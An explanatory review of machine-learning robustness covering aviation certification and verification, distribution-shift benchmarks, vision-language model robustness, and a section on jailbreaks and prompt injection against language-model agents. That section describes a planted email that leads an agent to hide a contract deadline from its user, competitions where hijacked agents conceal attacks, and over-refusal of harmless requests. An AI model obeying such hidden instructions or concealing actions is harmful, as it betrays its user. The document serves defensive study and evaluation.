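Aircraft makers need evidence that will satisfy a regulator, but conventional certification assumes that engineers wrote the software's instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other organisations, lists seven main challenges for certifying systems that use machine learning, including robustness, verifiability and explainability.

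Collins Aerospace has supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be checked limit how far the estimate may move when sensor readings vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Seven tools solved all 62 cases in 2026 and found 17 of the properties false. Collins regards this kind of assessment as a crucial step towards showing that a model has no unintended functions.

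EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA argues that the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. The evidence it lists includes the intended function, the data, expected performance, explainability, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring in service. A proof about a network could support the claims about performance, but it would not address most of this list.

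### Proving the right property

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only the property and range someone specified. The proof of the third ACAS Xu property, for example, can leave out a lot. At the speeds the property specifies, two aircraft at the same height and 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second. The proof doesn't cover the same encounter ten seconds earlier, when a turn could still help. It also doesn't show that following the advice will prevent a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move afterwards as well. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of that question.

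Defenders of verification reply that the specification is at least explicit, so anyone can read the figure of 1,800 feet, object to it and ask for a wider range. The 35 violations of the second property also forced the engineers to decide whether the network or their own expectation was wrong, which a high score on test encounters would not have done.

This reply is convincing for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs are physical quantities that engineers can discuss. It is weaker for images, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian. Researchers often consider only small changes to particular photographs, or ranges that are meaningful but tiny. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, for example, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

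Language is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that verifying a property for all inputs is feasible only if a formal rule defines which inputs count. Without one, a verifier that can only query the model might have to try every text, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" as a separate challenge, and for images and language it may be harder to overcome than the limits of the verifiers.

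## Image recognition under changed conditions

Researchers can collect pictures taken in new conditions and count an image classifier's mistakes on them, though they cannot prove that it will work in a new city. No attacker chooses these pictures, so the results show the effects of ordinary changes in weather, cameras and places rather than the worst case. Researchers often train a model on ImageNet's photographs and test it on later collections with the same categories.

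### Kinds of change, and shortcuts

Covariate shift is a change in the images that leaves the correct label for any given image the same, as when there is more fog. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, as when a clinic starts to see sicker patients. Concept drift is a change in which label is correct for a given image, as when doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shifts by where the data come from. In domain generalisation, the test data come from a source that was absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the sources are the same but their proportions differ, and researchers usually report accuracy for the group where the model does worst. Test data can also contain new varieties of a familiar category. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trains models on 383 varieties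 from 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, and tests them on 3,872 other varieties from the same categories.

Shifts reduce performance most in models that have learned shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose three hospitals supply tissue slides, and one of them, a cancer centre, uses a darker stain. A model could score well by treating dark slides as cancerous, then fail at a fourth hospital that stains all its slides dark. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment with trucks and buses. When the researchers raised the share of white trucks in the data from 75 to 90 per cent, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 per cent, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test fell by 21 per cent. Models learn shortcuts even when the task is easy to learn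 without them, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

### Damaged pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test pictures. The damage includes noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds are harder than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early neural network. For corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

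CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five levels. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 kinds of damage, and lower is better.

A low score can reflect accuracy on clean pictures rather than robustness to damage. In an invented example, a newer network misclassifies 24 per cent of clean pictures, and 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72 per cent at the five levels of fog. AlexNet misclassifies 44 per cent of clean pictures, and 60, 68, 76, 84 and 92 per cent in fog. The newer network's corruption error is 280/380, or 74 per cent. But fog raises both networks' error rates by the same amount at each level. The relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at each level before dividing, is therefore 160/160, or 100 per cent.

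ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 per cent, against a baseline of 100 per cent for AlexNet, but its error on clean pictures was also much lower, at 23.9 per cent against 43.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

### New photographs, hospitals and regions

Image damage added by software may not resemble the changes that occur when models are in use. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original. The best model's accuracy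 fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The obvious suspicion was that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test pictures. If so, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. They gained slightly more:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models nearly recovered their original scores. But people did about equally well on both sets in an experiment cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

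WILDS collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, models look for tumours in tissue slides. Average accuracy was 93.2 per cent at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3 per cent at a new one. In another, models classify land use in satellite images taken years after the training images. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3 per cent, compared with 48.6 per cent for models that had also trained on images from the later period. The second comparison isolates the effect of the shift better because both figures come from the same kind of test images, whereas the new hospital's slides might be harder to classify.

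Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell a lot, so WILDS does not show how often real shifts are harmful. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which self-driving systems had to recognise objects in new locations.

### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in ImageNetV2 is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. After they converted both accuracies to positions on the normal curve, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4 per cent among 162 models on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

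A better score on new photographs may therefore mean only that a model is better at recognising photographs in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the old and new data, and β is the new accuracy that the line predicts. If the line predicts 60 per cent and a model scores 66, its effective robustness is 6 points.

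A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on the old data, so Taori and colleagues also report whether a method raises accuracy on the new data. In one test, they used the video frame that a model was most likely to get wrong among nearly identical neighbours. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

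### Where the line fails

The tissue slides showed no clear linear relationship between accuracy at the old hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at the old hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. The linear fit was also poor for pictures with added random noise, but it improved greatly when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures.

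The line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on new data sometimes slopes downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that as training on the tissue slides went on, accuracy often rose at the hospitals that supplied the training data while it fell at the new one. They found similar trade-offs, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. A model that gradually relied more on a shortcut would be expected to show this pattern. The pattern disappeared when they kept only models trained for the same length of time, which may be why earlier studies missed it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can also reverse the line when the data contain many irrelevant features.

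A positive correlation between models' accuracy on old and new data can also hide a negative one within a large part of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on the old and new X-rays was 0.86. But it was −0.60 on a subset containing 77 per cent of the new images, so the positive correlation must have come from the remaining 23 per cent. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

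Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would reverse the correlation, then measured it on models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed little trend either way. On a dataset of drawings and photographs, the search found only a small reversed subset. These checks make it hard to dismiss the X-ray result as a chance pattern that any thorough search would find. A hospital that picked the model with the best average performance could therefore get a worse one for many of its patients.

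### Which training methods help

Researchers have proposed many training methods to handle distribution shift. Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error. CORAL and IRM aim to learn features that work across environments. CORAL makes the statistics of a model's internal features similar in each environment, and IRM looks for features for which the same simple classifier is best in every environment. Koh and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error.

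| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Land use, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Animals, new cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | 56.0 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

The hospital scores varied by 6 to 8 points between repeated runs, so smaller differences in those scores mean little. The specialised methods clearly helped only with the comments, where the groups were known in advance.

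Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven sets of images, searching for good settings the same way each time. They too found that ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. On a mix of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5 for the best earlier published result. This is partly because they used larger networks than most earlier work and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures). They also note that many papers did not say how they had chosen their settings, so some may have used the test data to choose them.

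The benchmarks may be partly to blame when specialised methods fail to beat ordinary training. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that if models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on the changed data, the test contains no harmful shortcut, so a method designed to avoid shortcuts has nothing to fix. Results on data with deliberate shortcuts give this argument some support. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), a method that prepares for the worst case among many possible shifts improved on ordinary training by 38.9 per cent on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. But several other specialised methods did worse than ordinary training on such data, so better benchmarks would not show an advantage for every method.

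Data augmentation works best when the developer can guess what will change. It made results at the new hospital less erratic, according to Miller and colleagues, but training on one kind of blur does not reliably protect against another. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models that used some technique meant to improve robustness and found that most gained nothing on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and it usually added just one or two points of effective robustness.

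Pretraining on varied pictures also helps more with some kinds of images than others. With satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both old and new ones, but the relationship between the two accuracies was the same as for models without pretraining. With wildlife camera photographs, the relationship was different. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints prepares models for new camera positions, which doesn't help with satellite images because they are always taken from directly above.

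### Declining to answer

A system could also detect unfamiliar inputs and leave those decisions to a person, which fits European funders' requests for systems that can detect when they are outside their limits. A detector scores each input, for instance by how far the network's activations are from those for the training pictures, and the system abstains when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones.

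Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they resemble the training data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) assembles 655 unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. Its figures imply that the best of 21 detectors missed about 65 per cent of them, 16.8 points more than on the hardest external test set. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that reducing a classifier's training data lowered its accuracy and worsened detection, especially for inputs similar to the training categories. Better ordinary training may therefore also help with abstention.

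Detection scores can also be misleadingly high when developers fit a detector on examples from the same collection they later use to test it, because the detector may learn to recognise that collection instead of unfamiliar images in general. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that this inflated the apparent gain. Fitting the detector on several other collections reduced the problem.

### Vision-language models

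Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them on pictures with 133 kinds and levels of damage. The models were openly available and had 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

Nine of these models scored between 85 and 91 per cent on general questions about undamaged pictures. Most mild damage lowered scores by a point or less, but each model lost between 26 and 34 points under at least one setting. How bad a picture looked to people was a poor guide to how much scores would fall. Severe darkening lowered them by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 kinds of severe damage did.

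Scores dropped less on university-level questions, but this is weak evidence of robust vision. Removing the picture altogether lowered scores by only 7 to 17 points on those questions, compared with 44 to 51 on the general questions, so damaging the picture had less room to lower them.

Accuracy can also hide a loss of reliability. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild image damage sometimes raised accuracy, because unstable answers flipped from wrong to right, while the models' confidence became a worse guide to correctness. The study used questions selected because damage changes the predictions, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary questions. *OODBench* (2026) compared unfamiliar images with images that were merely hard. The models whose performance dropped most on one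 kind were not generally those whose performance dropped most on the other, so testing on hard images is a poor substitute for testing under changed conditions.

### Robustness or familiarity?

Many recent models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web, and they do much better on ImageNet-C than older models. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) doubt that this improvement shows robustness to new conditions, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. They easily found examples of the kinds of damage ImageNet-C tests in LAION, a large public collection used for training.

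Researchers invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with image fragments. One model trained on two billion web pictures correctly classified 99.8 per cent of undistorted pictures in 16 categories, but only 45.2 per cent of the mosaics and 24.6 per cent of the pictures covered with fragments. Further training on the same distortions raised these scores to 80.6 and 67.4 per cent, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information for the model to do better.

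This supports the view that high scores on ImageNet-C partly reflect familiarity. But Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the new distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted pictures. The models had probably never seen these distortions, so familiarity cannot explain all of their progress. The amount of data cannot fully explain it either. Taori and colleagues compared two models trained on the same 300 million pictures by different methods, and one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points while the other's was slightly below zero.

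The dispute hardly matters for fog, because the developer of a pedestrian detector can add foggy pictures to the training data and test on others. It does matter for conditions that nobody thought to photograph. LAION-C can stand in for those conditions only while models haven't been trained on its distortions, so Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on it. However, the images are public, and future datasets collected from the web may well include them.

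## Language models and hostile instructions

Adding fog to a photograph, or letting an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, seldom changes what it shows. Text has no comparable limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Researchers who test language models therefore usually let the attacker write anything in a particular place, such as a chat window or the body of an email.

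A chatbot fails if it breaks one of its developer's rules, for example by helping somebody build a weapon. An agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account, also fails if it takes an action its user did not authorise.

### Forbidden requests and hidden instructions

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else tries to steal private data, delete files or otherwise harm the user by putting instructions in a document, web page or message that the agent reads.

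In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Hidden instructions are hard to defend against because a useful agent has to act on what it reads, and ordinary documents often contain legitimate instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in content the agent processed.

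### What counts as a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, but researchers calculate it in at least two ways. Suppose an attacker makes 10 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests, and 5 of the requests succeed once each. The success rate is 1 per cent if researchers count attempts and 10 per cent if they count requests.

An attack's measured success also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the answers in several ways. An attack based on translation succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7 per cent of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely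 translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend on the judge.

Companies and outside testers also disagree about this. When a researcher shared an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek.

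A defence can achieve a perfect score by refusing every request, so researchers also need to report how many harmless requests the system refuses and how well an agent still does its ordinary tasks.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

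Real attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 1 per cent could also mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, in which case repeating a request would not help. Results usually fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 90 per cent after 12 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6 per cent, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. However, attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts.

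Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, without any clever attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in their original wording. The stricter judge found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once, but found at least one for half of the requests when the model answered each 100 times.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the test cases after one query. After ten queries, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models.

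In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Most scenarios also required the agent to conceal the attack from its user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate. The organisers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about each agent's task than most real attackers would. But the rates average over all attempts, including clumsy ones, so a skilled attacker might do much better.

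Developers now publish similar figures for their own models. The table lists some from 2026, as reported by VentureBeat (including its article on Claude Opus 4.8), TechRepublic and The Decoder.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, without safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
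| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions | 1 | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Most rows are not comparable because the tests used different attacks and settings. The two rows for Opus 4.8 are comparable, and they show that safeguards cut the attack success rate by about 70 per cent. Opus 5 improved on the 5.5 per cent that Opus 4.8 scored on the Gray Swan test. It also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

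### Three kinds of defence

Developers can train the model to resist, add separate classifiers, or limit what the whole system can do.

Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse forbidden requests and ignore hostile instructions. It adds little or no delay in use and can help a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But training can make a model too cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones.

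Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well many models detect attacks contained in web pages. GPT-5.4 caught 92.1 per cent of the attacks, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of harmless pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4 per cent but wrongly flagged about 17 per cent.

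A false-alarm rate of even 5 per cent is high when attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, then among 100,000 pages GPT-5.4 would catch 92 of the 100 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Attackers can also write instructions aimed at the classifier, since it reads the same pages as the agent. Cao and colleagues trained their own classifier against such instructions and against an attacker that adapts to it, an approach similar to adversarial training for images. They report almost perfect detection on unfamiliar test sets and few false alarms. Their classifier runs alongside the agent, so it need not slow the agent down.

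Developers sometimes accept false alarms deliberately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wide safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, so they block some harmless work. The company reduces this problem by releasing the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos.

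System-level defenses limit what a model can do if it is fooled. In one design, the system makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, then enforces that plan with ordinary code. If the user asked for a summary of today's emails, the plan includes reading messages but not sending them, so an email cannot make the agent forward a password. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance also advises developers to limit the damage from successful manipulation.

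Even with this protection, a hostile email could make the agent leave the contract deadline out of the summary, because writing a summary is part of the plan. A fixed plan also rules out some useful requests, such as "do what my manager asks in this email".

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) argue that many defences run computationally demanding checks at every step, which makes agents slower and less useful even when nobody is attacking. Their system waits until the agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a message. It then removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and measures how much less likely the action becomes. If a web page contributed more than the user's request, another model removes the suspicious instructions from the page and the agent decides again. On two benchmarks, this reduced attack success to nearly zero,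 while speed and task performance stayed close to those of an undefended agent.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Such results call for caution, because many defences against text attacks have failed under adaptive attack, as image defences did before them. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to them and broke all twelve, in most cases with success rates above 90 per cent. Several system designs have nearly eliminated successful attacks on a standard benchmark, but that benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks.

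Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an attacking agent that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Only one of nine configurations withstood the attacks. It used a filter in ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

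This is strong evidence, but only for a narrow task, because a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice. Zero failures in 15,000 attempts also does not prove that failure is impossible. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.02 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Who refused?

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that researchers also credit guardrails with refusals that come from the model. A guardrail here is a classifier that screens requests before the model answers. Either can refuse a request, and published results usually count both kinds of refusal together. Telling the two kinds apart takes no extra work, because the guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed message.

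Zhang and colleagues put one guardrail in front of two open models and counted refusals in batches of 100 harmful requests:

| What the guardrail reads | Guardrail blocks | Model refuses | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

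The last setting cannot occur in real use, because an attacker would not supply the original request. But test software often stores both versions, so an evaluator can easily give the guardrail the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues show this error in their own measurements but do not claim it is common in published results.

To find out how many attacks would have succeeded without the guardrail, researchers need to test the model alone. In the realistic setting, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100, but the number of successful attacks fell by only 9 to 20, so many of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. In another test, the model alone answered most of the harmful requests, and adding a guardrail that could read images cut successful attacks from 60 to 2 per cent. A buyer therefore cannot judge a guardrail without knowing which model it will protect.

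### Raising the cost or guaranteeing the outcome

Nobody can list every harmful text, but a defence can still be useful if it makes attacks take more time and money, because attackers have limited amounts of both. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a successful attack took about 12 attempts on average against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. More attempts also give a developer more chances to notice an attacker and close the account.

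This argument works better for jailbreaks than for hidden instructions. Somebody who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need an account on the target system, and can test them on other systems first. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. They also found one template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single page can also reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read an attack that works 0.5 per cent of the time, it hijacks about 50 of them.

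People who want guarantees argue that this is too many when one action can empty a bank account. However, some guarantees rest on doubtful assumptions. Kim and colleagues prove that the probability of a malicious action is at most

T × N × e^−(β + γ)

where T is the number of steps, N is the number of possible malicious actions, β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when it sees no outside text, and γ measures how far the cleaned text favours the right action. With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, the bound is 0.2 per cent if β + γ is 10, but 34 per cent if it is 5. The proof assumes that cleaning always works well enough to make γ positive, which is exactly what an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

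A rule in ordinary code does not depend on assumptions about the model. If the code allows payments only to approved recipients, a hijacked agent cannot pay anyone else, as long as the code is correct and the agent cannot change the list. It seems reasonable to require such rules wherever a single wrong action could do serious harm. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent rule against misleading summaries or forbidden advice, so making those attacks harder is a more realistic target.

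## Research calls in the European Union, China and the United States

Governments also fund research on explainability and robustness, and their calls for proposals describe the results they want. Three current programmes cover both goals. The European Union's programme lets each project choose how to measure its success. China's sets many numerical targets, but hardly any of them are for explainability or robustness. The United States programme concentrates on military and intelligence uses and includes better measurement among its research problems.

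### Two versions of a European call

The EU funds research through Horizon Europe, its programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission planned to open a €30 million call named "Explainable and Robust AI" on 15 November 2023, but cancelled it that day, according to Ideal-ist's page on the call. A month earlier, the Commission had said it was considering new topics to keep up with AI, possibly including generative AI. The replacement call opened in April 2024 with €15 million for two projects, according to Ideal-ist's page on it.

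Both versions are titled *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, and their texts on CORDIS, the EU's research database, are mostly the same. The second adds a paragraph about generative AI, which says that current methods normally cannot explain these systems' outputs and that the outputs are sometimes made up. It also adds four suggested approaches, including fine-tuning foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. It includes a request for experts from the sectors where people will use the systems.

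The goals hardly changed, although generative models are much harder to explain and test than most earlier systems. When a lender's model gives a low score, the applicant has one result to ask about, but a language model might write a whole report, and a user could ask about any sentence in it.

Under both versions, a project need only contribute to one of two outcomes, more robust systems or more explainable ones, even though the title joins the two with "and". A team can therefore win a grant for one goal and do little about the other.

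### What the European wording leaves open

Under the call, explanations should be "adequate, meaningful and complete" where they are relevant. If the system is a neural network, a complete explanation would be far too long for the user to understand, so it would not be meaningful. Elsewhere, the call requires explanations of how the system reached a conclusion to be meaningful to the user, but it doesn't specify who the user is or how to check that an explanation is meaningful. DARPA's Explainable AI programme found that users may rate an explanation as clear and still make worse decisions with it.

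The demand that systems recognise their operating limits is easier to test. Suppose, in an invented example, that a car with a pedestrian detector makes 1,000 drives through fog and the detector fails on 40 of them. The system gives a warning on 90 drives, including 30 of the 40 with failures. It catches 75 per cent of the failures, but two-thirds of its warnings are unnecessary. A system that warned on every drive would catch all the failures and be useless. A proper target therefore needs limits on both missed failures and false alarms, and the call sets neither.

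It also accepts that better explanations and robustness may come with "an acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency", but doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable or who decides. Adversarial training, for example, lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 percentage points on average. That might not matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it would matter a great deal in one that detects tumours. Randomised smoothing greatly reduces efficiency. In other cases no loss is necessary, as with the readable credit model that matched the black-box models.

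Every proposal must include ways to measure progress, such as benchmarks and key performance indicators, but the applicants choose them. An earlier Horizon call, which CORDIS lists as *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, asked for guaranteed or verifiable expected levels of accuracy, robustness and other technical performance, with corresponding confidence levels. The call didn't set these levels, but applicants who followed its wording would have had to commit to some. The 2024 calls ask only for "known verifiability and reproducibility".

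### The European projects and their indicators

The second version attracted 131 proposals. According to Ideal-ist's copy of the evaluation results, 92 passed the quality threshold and together requested €673 million, about 45 times the planned budget. The Commission selected three, one more than planned. The cut-off was 15, the highest possible score, so a proposal could fail because one evaluator had a small reservation. Reviewers were also comparing projects with very different aims.

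**AIXPERT**, which runs from June 2025 to May 2028, is mainly about explainability. Martel Innovate, one of the partners, announced in 2025 that the project has €7.5 million from Horizon Europe and the Swiss government. The team plans a platform of AI agents that can be placed around many kinds of model to explain what the models do. CORDIS lists trials in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries.

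**RobustifAI** is a project on the robustness of generative AI in systems that combine people, computers and physical machinery. It started in June 2025 with €9.3 million for three years (TU Wien Informatics, *RobustifAI Launch!*, 2025). Its CORDIS summary distinguishes technical, operational and user robustness. The 18 partners plan to build human needs into the models, combine neural networks with symbolic techniques, and help systems adapt to changes in their users and surroundings.

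**TURING** (September 2025 to August 2028) trains foundation models to simulate physical systems for nuclear energy, particle physics and weather forecasting. Its CORDIS summary describes poor generalisation, bias, ethical concerns and inaccuracy as "issues of robustness", a category so broad that almost any improvement to a model would count as progress on robustness. A narrower target, such as a maximum forecasting error for weather patterns absent from the training data, would be easier to judge.

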